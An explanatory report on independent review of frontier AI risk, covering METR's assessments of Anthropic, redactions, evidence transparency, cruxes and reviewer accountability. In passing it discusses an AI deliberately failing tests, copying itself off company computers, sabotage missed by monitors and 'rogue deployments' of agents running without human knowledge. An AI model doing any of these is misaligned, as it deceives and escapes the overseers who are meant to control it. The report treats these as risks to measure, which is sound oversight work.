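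For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or a blank where respondents can enter any percentage. It also suggested tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power.

### Low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the eight-claim argument about misaligned models. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the argument more than the evidence. The reviewers in 2025 had found the error about training pressure by asking for further details.

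The November review, which covered automated research, drew on much more information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with Anthropic's researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, while Anthropic judged that they had not. METR's two conclusions are consistent because an early warning threshold should be reached before the danger arises. The disagreement mattered in practice because Anthropic's policy requires extra record-keeping when the threshold is met. A review that reported only whether METR agreed about the risk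 would have omitted the disagreement about the threshold.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of AI progress to roughly double, so readers had good reason to care how close the company was to that point. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this statement with the private version that METR read.

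| Source | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low; but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97, according to one leading indicator |

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A speed-up of 1.97 is below two, so the public sentence is consistent with that indicator, but the difference is only 1.5%. If the best estimate is 1.97 and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but few readers would take "not yet" to mean a chance anywhere near 46%.

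Anthropic and METR had the same figures but disagreed about how to describe an uncertain estimate that falls almost exactly on a threshold, so more data from Anthropic's files would not have ended the dispute. If Anthropic had published the estimate with a range, readers could have compared it with the threshold themselves.

Later statements don't settle what was true in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November review, covers a later period. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from that assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR, but not on this project, and had not seen the unredacted version. That week, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale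 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a few days later it told investors that it had. Expected progress also counts toward the threshold, so the company could have met it in November because of models that did not exist in July.

### One reviewer, chosen by the company

All of these reviews come from one organisation. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the 2025 report internally, and likewise accepted the risk level but doubted parts of the argument. However, METR received a draft of that review soon after starting its own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended for this reason that reviewers make their first assessments separately, when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case.

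Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

These ties matter more for some of METR's grades than for others. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in October 2025, and again in March, May and November 2026. A reviewer reluctant to embarrass Anthropic might have agreed each time whatever the risk was, so readers who share Gyges's suspicion should treat the agreement as weak evidence. But they don't have to trust METR to see that an answer of "below 50%" can't establish that a risk is very low, so grading the reasoning separately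 gives them something they can check. The May review is some evidence against the suspicion, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the miscounted reply.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can criticise a release, but it can't prevent one.

### Who could stop a review from appearing

Until October 2026, Anthropic could also have kept some of METR's reviews from the public.

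| Review | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could check the review under a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| May 2026 | Could redact it or veto it | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Could redact it or veto it | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | METR describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

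An unused veto can still have an effect, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking their review, but readers can't verify this. Readers also can't tell from published reviews how many Anthropic would have blocked. One term of the May review let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. This made secret blocking harder, because people could have asked why if no review had followed.

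Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis.

### Claims and risk levels that reviewers could share

In the May review, METR chose which claims to grade and paraphrased some of them, because Anthropic's report didn't mark any as essential. Another reviewer with the same opinions might have picked different claims and produced a different pattern of grades. For example, if a reviewer split the weak survey argument into five claims, the table would have five poor grades instead of one. Anthropic numbered the claims about misalignment in its August report, so several reviewers could now grade the same list and compare their grades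 claim by claim.

METR's reviews also don't define "low" or "very low" risk. In the summary of its 2025 review, METR agrees that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 is "low", and in a later passage it agrees that the risk from internal use is "very low". By August 2026 the difference between these terms was important enough for Anthropic to announce a change from one to the other. Two readers who both estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000 could still disagree about Anthropic's claim that it is "very low", if one takes the term to mean less than 1 in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean less than 1 in 100,000.

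METR lets others decide how much risk is acceptable, which keeps its grades useful to people with different thresholds. But those people need a figure to compare with their thresholds, even if only a broad range. Ruth can't tell from the word "agree" whether METR's estimate is above or below her 1% limit.

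## When the evidence is confidential and the verdict is public

Ruth could compare METR's published estimate with her threshold, but she would have to take the estimate on trust if METR couldn't publish the evidence behind it. In November 2026, for example, METR published an estimate, with a range, of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

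### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

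Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had climbed about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

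When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, if the pace has exactly doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. But other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, taken by emoji reaction in a chat program, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

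### What readers could still check

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it disclosed both. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

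METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

| Question | What readers received | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | Index results, their interval and alternative analyses | Other measurements, including estimates of algorithmic progress |
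| Is AI the main cause? | METR's guess of 80%, staff polls, some remarks from interviews | METR's main reasons for crediting AI |
| Could progress accelerate further? | METR's conclusion that it saw no clear bottleneck | Its analysis of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

Readers can therefore argue in some detail about the first question. Cotra, working from the public version, used the doubled pace to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimated ten times. Someone who prefers the 1.4 figure would get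 a much smaller number from the same calculation. But neither reader can check whether AI or hiring caused the change.

Readers may also disagree about how strong the confidential evidence is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects that METR has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make public. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

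Readers who see only a conclusion can't adjust it for specific evidence they distrust. Suppose a reviewer has three independent pieces of confidential evidence about whether a company has crossed a threshold, and gives them likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 0.5. Their product is 6, so someone who started at even odds would end up 86% confident that the company had crossed it. Ruth thinks the first piece, a forecast by the company's staff, is nearly worthless and would give it a ratio of only 1.2. If she could see the evidence, she would go from even odds to 64%. If the reviewer publishes only "probably crossed", she can distrust the reviewer in general, but she can't reduce the weight given to the forecast. She also can't find out that Omar disagrees with her about staff forecasts.

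Limited disclosures can still be useful. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the usual pace. METR's analysis also included unreleased models, which made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Readers learned this without being told how Anthropic had trained those models.

Researchers outside a company can also test the models it has released. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's results for public models showed abilities relevant to AI research improving quickly, and that the improvement was getting harder to measure. Other people can test the same models, but the results can't show how fast a company is improving the ones it keeps to itself.

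### The case for evidence transparency

Cotra (2026) had argued for more openness six weeks before the assessment came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* defines evidence transparency as publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying about what they had seen, but they wouldn't have to accept the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

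Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them. An auditor can pass or fail a company against an agreed standard, but AI safety doesn't have one yet, and people need evidence to develop it.

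One of the three benefits Cotra expects from transparency is that companies could learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally hard to exchange detailed information privately, so their researchers read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports. These documents rarely contain enough practical detail. If K's developer published how it monitors its coding agents and how often the monitor misses sabotage, another company could try the same monitor on its own agents.

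Transparency would also let scientists outside the companies join debates about safety standards. Like everyone else, these scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI, but they have much less to gain from faster development than company employees do. Cotra expects their involvement to lead to standards that balance safety and speed differently.

The third benefit is that people could evaluate the evaluators. A company that wants a favourable verdict might hire a friendly evaluator, and a short statement that the risk is low would look much the same whether the evaluator was careful or careless. Publishing the methods and evidence makes it easier to tell them apart.

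Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible, because evaluators have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as someone at METR. Readers of the November assessment were much further from this standard.

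### Reasons to withhold evidence

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

The first reason is strongest for working attacks. A complete transcript of K breaking into a bank's network would help reviewers judge K's ability, but it would also help criminals break into banks. Developers can sometimes hide only the dangerous steps, as they can with biological tests. Misuse is a much weaker reason for withholding an estimate of how fast a company's research is progressing, since a criminal could do little with it.

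For that kind of evidence, the main concern is that competitors will learn from it. This is partly a safety concern, because if AI is improving faster than people can make it safe, publishing a method that speeds up research could make matters worse. Cotra's first benefit also depends on competitors learning from reports, and those who can learn safety methods from a report can also learn how to build better models from it. Evaluators may be able to separate the two kinds of information when they study a monitor, but this is harder when they study the pace of research, since the best evidence of acceleration may include the improvements that caused it.

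Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Both motives favoured redaction, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular deletion. Publishing the evidence after a delay would make it less valuable to competitors. But if the pace of progress has doubled, six months now brings as much progress as a year used to, so evidence delayed that long might come too late to affect decisions about the models it describes.

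Wider access also gives attackers more places to steal information from. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The incidents are a reason to limit how many copies of the evidence leave a company, though they don't show that evaluators are less secure than the companies themselves.

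A duty to disclose bad results can also discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose K's developer thinks a new sabotage test has a 20% chance of producing an embarrassing result. If it must publish the result but doesn't have to run the test, it can avoid the embarrassment by not testing. Requiring the test as well as the disclosure removes this option, at least for tests the regulator has thought of. For other tests, a company could report which ones it considered and abandoned.

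Similarly, METR had planned for its assessment to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. METR hadn't reached any conclusion by then, so dropping it is weak evidence that the result would have been bad. Because METR disclosed the change, readers at least know that nobody outside the company has checked the split.

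Evaluators face a related problem when a company refuses them access. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways to respond. If evaluators give their best guess, a company doing worse than they would guess benefits from hiding it. If they give a bad score for the missing information, the company has a reason to share, but readers can't treat the score as the evaluators' actual estimate, and the company can dismiss it as uninformed. Evaluators could instead publish both their best guess and the highest risk that the available evidence doesn't rule out.

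### Partial remedies

The same post uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reporting only that things look fine based on private information, without giving the facts. Several arrangements give readers more than this without publishing everything, and they differ in how much they give outsiders to debate.

| Arrangement | What a reader can infer | What outsiders can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
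| Redactions marked in place | Which steps depend on hidden material | The visible steps, and how much the hidden ones could matter |
| Reviewer's statement on redactions | Whether the reviewer thinks hidden material affects the conclusion | Mainly whether to trust the reviewer |
| Signed checklist | Which facts the company vouches for | What follows from those facts |
| Tiers of access | What each group was able to examine | Little, unless the groups publish their evidence |
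| Several reviewers with full access | Whether informed people disagree | The reviewers' reasons, if they publish them |

A marked redaction lets readers work out how much the missing information could matter. In K's 300 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate of observed sabotage was 1%. Suppose the developer had blacked out the share of planted sabotage that its grader caught. A reader willing to accept a true rate of 2% would need the grader to catch at least half. The developer, or a reviewer who has seen the number, could confirm that it was above 50% without publishing it. A stricter reader could apply a higher standard to the same hidden number by asking whether it was above 80%.

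METR saw Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk both with and without redactions. It judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Readers had to trust that judgment, but they could see which parts of the argument were missing.

A report without redactions may depend even more on confidential evidence than one with them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the employee survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying data. A complete statement about confidentiality therefore needs to cover evidence the author summarised or left out, as well as redacted text.

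A reviewer's statement that redactions don't affect the conclusion is useful to readers who trust the reviewer and care about the same conclusion, but it may not help anyone else. For example, a reviewer could truthfully write that nothing important to the overall risk is missing, even if the company removed the only figure on fraud. In its November statement, METR instead warned readers that much of its most informative evidence was missing. That warning is a good reason to put less weight on the public evidence alone, but readers can't tell from it whether the hidden evidence supports or weakens the verdict.

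In a signed assurance checklist, a company confirms specific facts that outsiders can't check, and a named employee takes responsibility for the answers. K's developer might confirm that it never penalised K for writing down misaligned thoughts, that its monitor covered all internal use, and that it reported every completed sabotage test. None of these statements would help a competitor much. Ruth and Omar could accept all three and still disagree about whether K is safe. But they would have to trust the company's answers, and a sincere answer can be wrong. When METR asked Anthropic to confirm a similar list in 2025, the error about training pressure came to light only after a further question. A checklist is therefore more reliable if a reviewer can ask for the records behind an answer.

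Developers can set tiers of access by who receives the evidence or by how deeply a tester can examine the model. The public might receive summaries, approved researchers the transcripts, and a few evaluators the internal data. When tiers are set by depth, the lowest lets a tester send prompts and read the answers, while higher tiers add the model's unedited reasoning, its internal calculations and the ability to train it further. If K's developer states which tier a reviewer had, readers can tell which problems the reviewer could have found. For example, a reviewer who could only send prompts would probably miss a fault that appears only in K's unedited reasoning.

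The six METR employees who gained access to Anthropic's internal tools in October are near the top of this range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, so this power covers some of the evidence but not the verdict. Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That should make METR's conclusions better informed, but it doesn't by itself help outsiders reach their own.

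Several evaluators with the same access would help outsiders more, because what outsiders learn would no longer depend entirely on one evaluator's choices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. But if each organisation studies a different subject, none of them will check another's judgement. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

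Even a single team can reveal some of its disagreements. METR wrote that its team was not unanimous about the doubling, and it could have published each member's estimate of the pace. Five estimates between 1.9 and 2.1 would show closer agreement than five between 1.2 and 3, even with all the evidence hidden. Anthropic might have objected, since Chan and Huamani report that its redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

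Elected officials could also see the full evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but suggests that Congress demand the complete version. Members of Congress would bring a wider range of values than one evaluator does. They would probably need technical advisers to interpret the data, and voters would still have to rely on what the members chose to disclose.

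### The approval procedure in METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also provided confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

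The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. The report organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity, so a reader can accept METR's findings about what the agents could do and still dispute whether they would try.

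The procedure protected METR's verdict better than its evidence. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. A reader who wanted those details for another purpose wouldn't know they were missing.

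METR also let companies withdraw without public notice at any time before they approved the use of their confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If one did, and it had the worst monitoring, the public report would describe the other four accurately and still give too favourable a picture of the industry.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected its work. It seldom pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report is of limited use to a reader who thinks one company is much riskier than the others.

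The same pressure could affect later assessments. In November, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers can consider these pressures when deciding how far to trust METR, but they can't tell which sentences would have been different without them.

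METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. One standard could be naming the participating companies before the work begins. A company could still withdraw after seeing its private report, but readers would know it had withdrawn.

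## How recorded disagreement leads to tests and decisions

Ruth and Omar may read the same record of K, the invented model, and still disagree about releasing it. They can then look for evidence that would change one of their verdicts. If there is none, or if it would take too much time or money to get, someone has to decide without it.

### Finding and ranking cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change at least one reviewer's verdict. To find one, each reviewer lists the open questions about K and estimates how likely K is to be dangerous under each possible answer. If any answer would move that estimate across the reviewer's threshold, the question is a crux.

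Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 4% chance that K is dangerous. Ruth would withhold it because her threshold is 1%, and Omar would release it because his is 10%. They agree on these estimates for four open questions.

| Open question | Chance of "yes" | Danger if yes | Danger if no | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers bypass K's current safeguards? | 20% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
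| Can K secretly copy itself out of the company's computers? | 2% | 53% | 3% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Did K fail hacking tasks on purpose? | 10% | 13% | 3% | 0 | 0.03 |
| Would K do better on a second set of practice networks? | 50% | 5% | 3% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns give the value of information, which is how much a reviewer expects to gain by learning the answer before deciding. The unit is the loss from withholding a safe model. Omar thinks releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as that. If attackers can bypass the safeguards, he puts the chance that K is dangerous at 18%, so his expected loss is 0.18 × 9 = 1.62 from releasing it and 0.82 from withholding it. Switching from release to withholding therefore lowers his expected loss by 0.80. The chance of a "yes" is 20%, so the answer is worth 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.16 to him. The answer is worth 0.40 to Ruth, who would change her verdict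 after a "no", which is more likely than a "yes".

If both reviewers put the loss from withholding a safe model at $10 million, Ruth should be willing to pay up to $4 million for a definite answer and Omar up to $1.6 million. A test is worth less if it is unreliable or delays the release of a safe model. A definite answer would also end their disagreement, because both would withhold K after a "yes" and release it after a "no".

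Answering the question about copying is less likely to change Omar's verdict than answering the one about deliberate failure, but it is worth almost three times as much to him because it could prevent a much worse mistake. More practice networks would slightly change both reviewers' estimates but not their verdicts, so they are worth nothing for this decision.

Researchers often rank questions by how far the answers would change people's beliefs. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use the formula

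value of information = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀),

where *p* is the current probability of the outcome, *q* is the chance of a "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities after a "yes" and a "no". *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at complete certainty. By this formula the question about safeguards is worth 0.07 bits and the one about practice networks 0.002 bits, although no verdict depends on the second. The formula is useful when readers have many different thresholds, but a developer with a decision to make should also check which answers would change it.

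A crux also has to be specific enough for someone to answer. If the question were "Are K's safeguards robust?", Ruth and Omar could read the same test report and each claim to be right. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to write cruxes for 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They measured how far prices moved when the answer to each crux became known, and gave unanswerable cruxes a score of zero. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. More capable models generally wrote better cruxes, so newer models may do better.

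### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

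Eleven participants were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two were experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk and included AI safety researchers. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

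The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence was unrelated to the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policymakers' and the public's response to AI as the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

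The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts for the most promising. The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, the answer would close only about 5% of the 23-point gap, or roughly one percentage point.

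Most of that convergence would come from a "no", which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030.

Apart from that question, the groups mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or an AI that tried to gain power. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. A US law requiring tests before release would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group.

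The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

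The project was small, and its organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap isn't typical of experts in general. But other projects have also found that discussion changes few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters barely influenced one another during four months of discussion in an earlier tournament. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

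People with very different beliefs about a risk can still reach the same verdict. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If the groups' final estimates, 0.12% and 20%, were the risk from releasing a single model, someone with a threshold of 0.1% would refuse the release on either estimate, while Omar, whose threshold is 10%, would refuse only on the higher one. Before paying for more research to narrow such a gap, a decision-maker should check whether their threshold falls between the two estimates.

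### Avoiding responsibility and choosing reviewers

Cruxes may stay unresolved for years, and a company has to decide in the meantime. Critics can object that separating evidence from verdicts lets everyone avoid responsibility for that decision. Testers can say that they only measured the model, reviewers that they only gave an opinion, and executives that no expert told them to stop. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, which leaves the decision with the developer.

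The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. It says that caution should be the default when experts warn of extinction but can't agree on the basic facts, but that evaluations let a company carry on until an outsider proves its model is dangerous. This is a serious problem if nobody has decided what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A company can avoid it by accepting the burden of proving that its model is safe, as in a safety case. Reviewers can apply that rule to the same evaluation records.

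A company could also pick a reviewer who is likely to agree with it. If K's developer wants to release the model, it can hire Omar and leave Ruth out. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers did 68% of these themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. These figures cover only what companies and funders disclose. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

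Adding more reviewers can make this worse if the company needs only one approval. Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* deals with a similar problem, in which any of several people can act alone and the most optimistic one goes ahead. It suggests that rational people can allow for this, just as sensible bidders lower their offers because auction winners have often overestimated the prize. Likewise, a company that gets one approval from five reviewers should trust that approval less than if it had asked only one reviewer.

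Requiring all five approvals has the opposite fault. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, the company would hold back 41% of safe models. Either rule may be reasonable, depending on how harmful each mistake would be, but the company should choose one before seeing the reviews and then publish every verdict with the reviewer's threshold. Readers could then see that Omar approved K at a 10% threshold and that Ruth, on the same evidence, did not.

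### Findings without a documented response

Even a well-chosen reviewer has little influence if the company ignores the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, November 2026) looks for public evidence of how companies responded to evaluations. It collects evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

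| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings, from 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

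The paper used AI companies' own safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard. It counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific, proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By this standard, 86% of the significant-risk findings had no adequate documented response.

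Companies may have considered or acted on some of the 86% of findings that have no documented response. Suppose a government institute shows that attackers can bypass K's safeguards. The developer fixes the flaw within a week but mentions only "safety improvements" in its next update. Under the paper's definition, this finding has no documented response because the company didn't connect the fix to the institute's work. A company may also keep a fix quiet so that attackers don't learn about the flaw, or it may have found the problem itself and credited its own staff. If it investigated a finding and had good reasons to reject it, there would be no mitigation to document.

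If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings that have no documented response, the share of all findings without any response would fall to 43%. They would have to have dealt with 137 of them to bring it below 10%. Outsiders can't tell how many were dealt with this way. The Belfer Center paper therefore concludes only that there is little public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that others can attribute and verify. Even a documented response is limited evidence, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

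Governments seldom stepped in. The paper found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### Keeping someone accountable

Several arrangements would make it harder for a decision-maker to ignore evidence or shift responsibility for a decision to a reviewer. The table shows how K's developer might use each one.

| Arrangement | What the developer could commit to | How it could fail |
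|---|---|---|
| Named decider | The chief safety officer decides, and signs a statement of reasons | The officer signs without reading the evidence |
| Threshold fixed in advance | No release if expert testers bypass the safeguards within 200 hours | The company changes the threshold after seeing the result |
| Published dissents | Ruth's objection appears in full, with what would change her mind | The company chooses reviewers who rarely object |
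| Duty to respond | Within 30 days, the company answers each serious finding with a fix or a reason for rejecting it | Nobody checks whether the fix works |
| Date for review | Approval ends after six months unless the officer renews it | The model changes much sooner |

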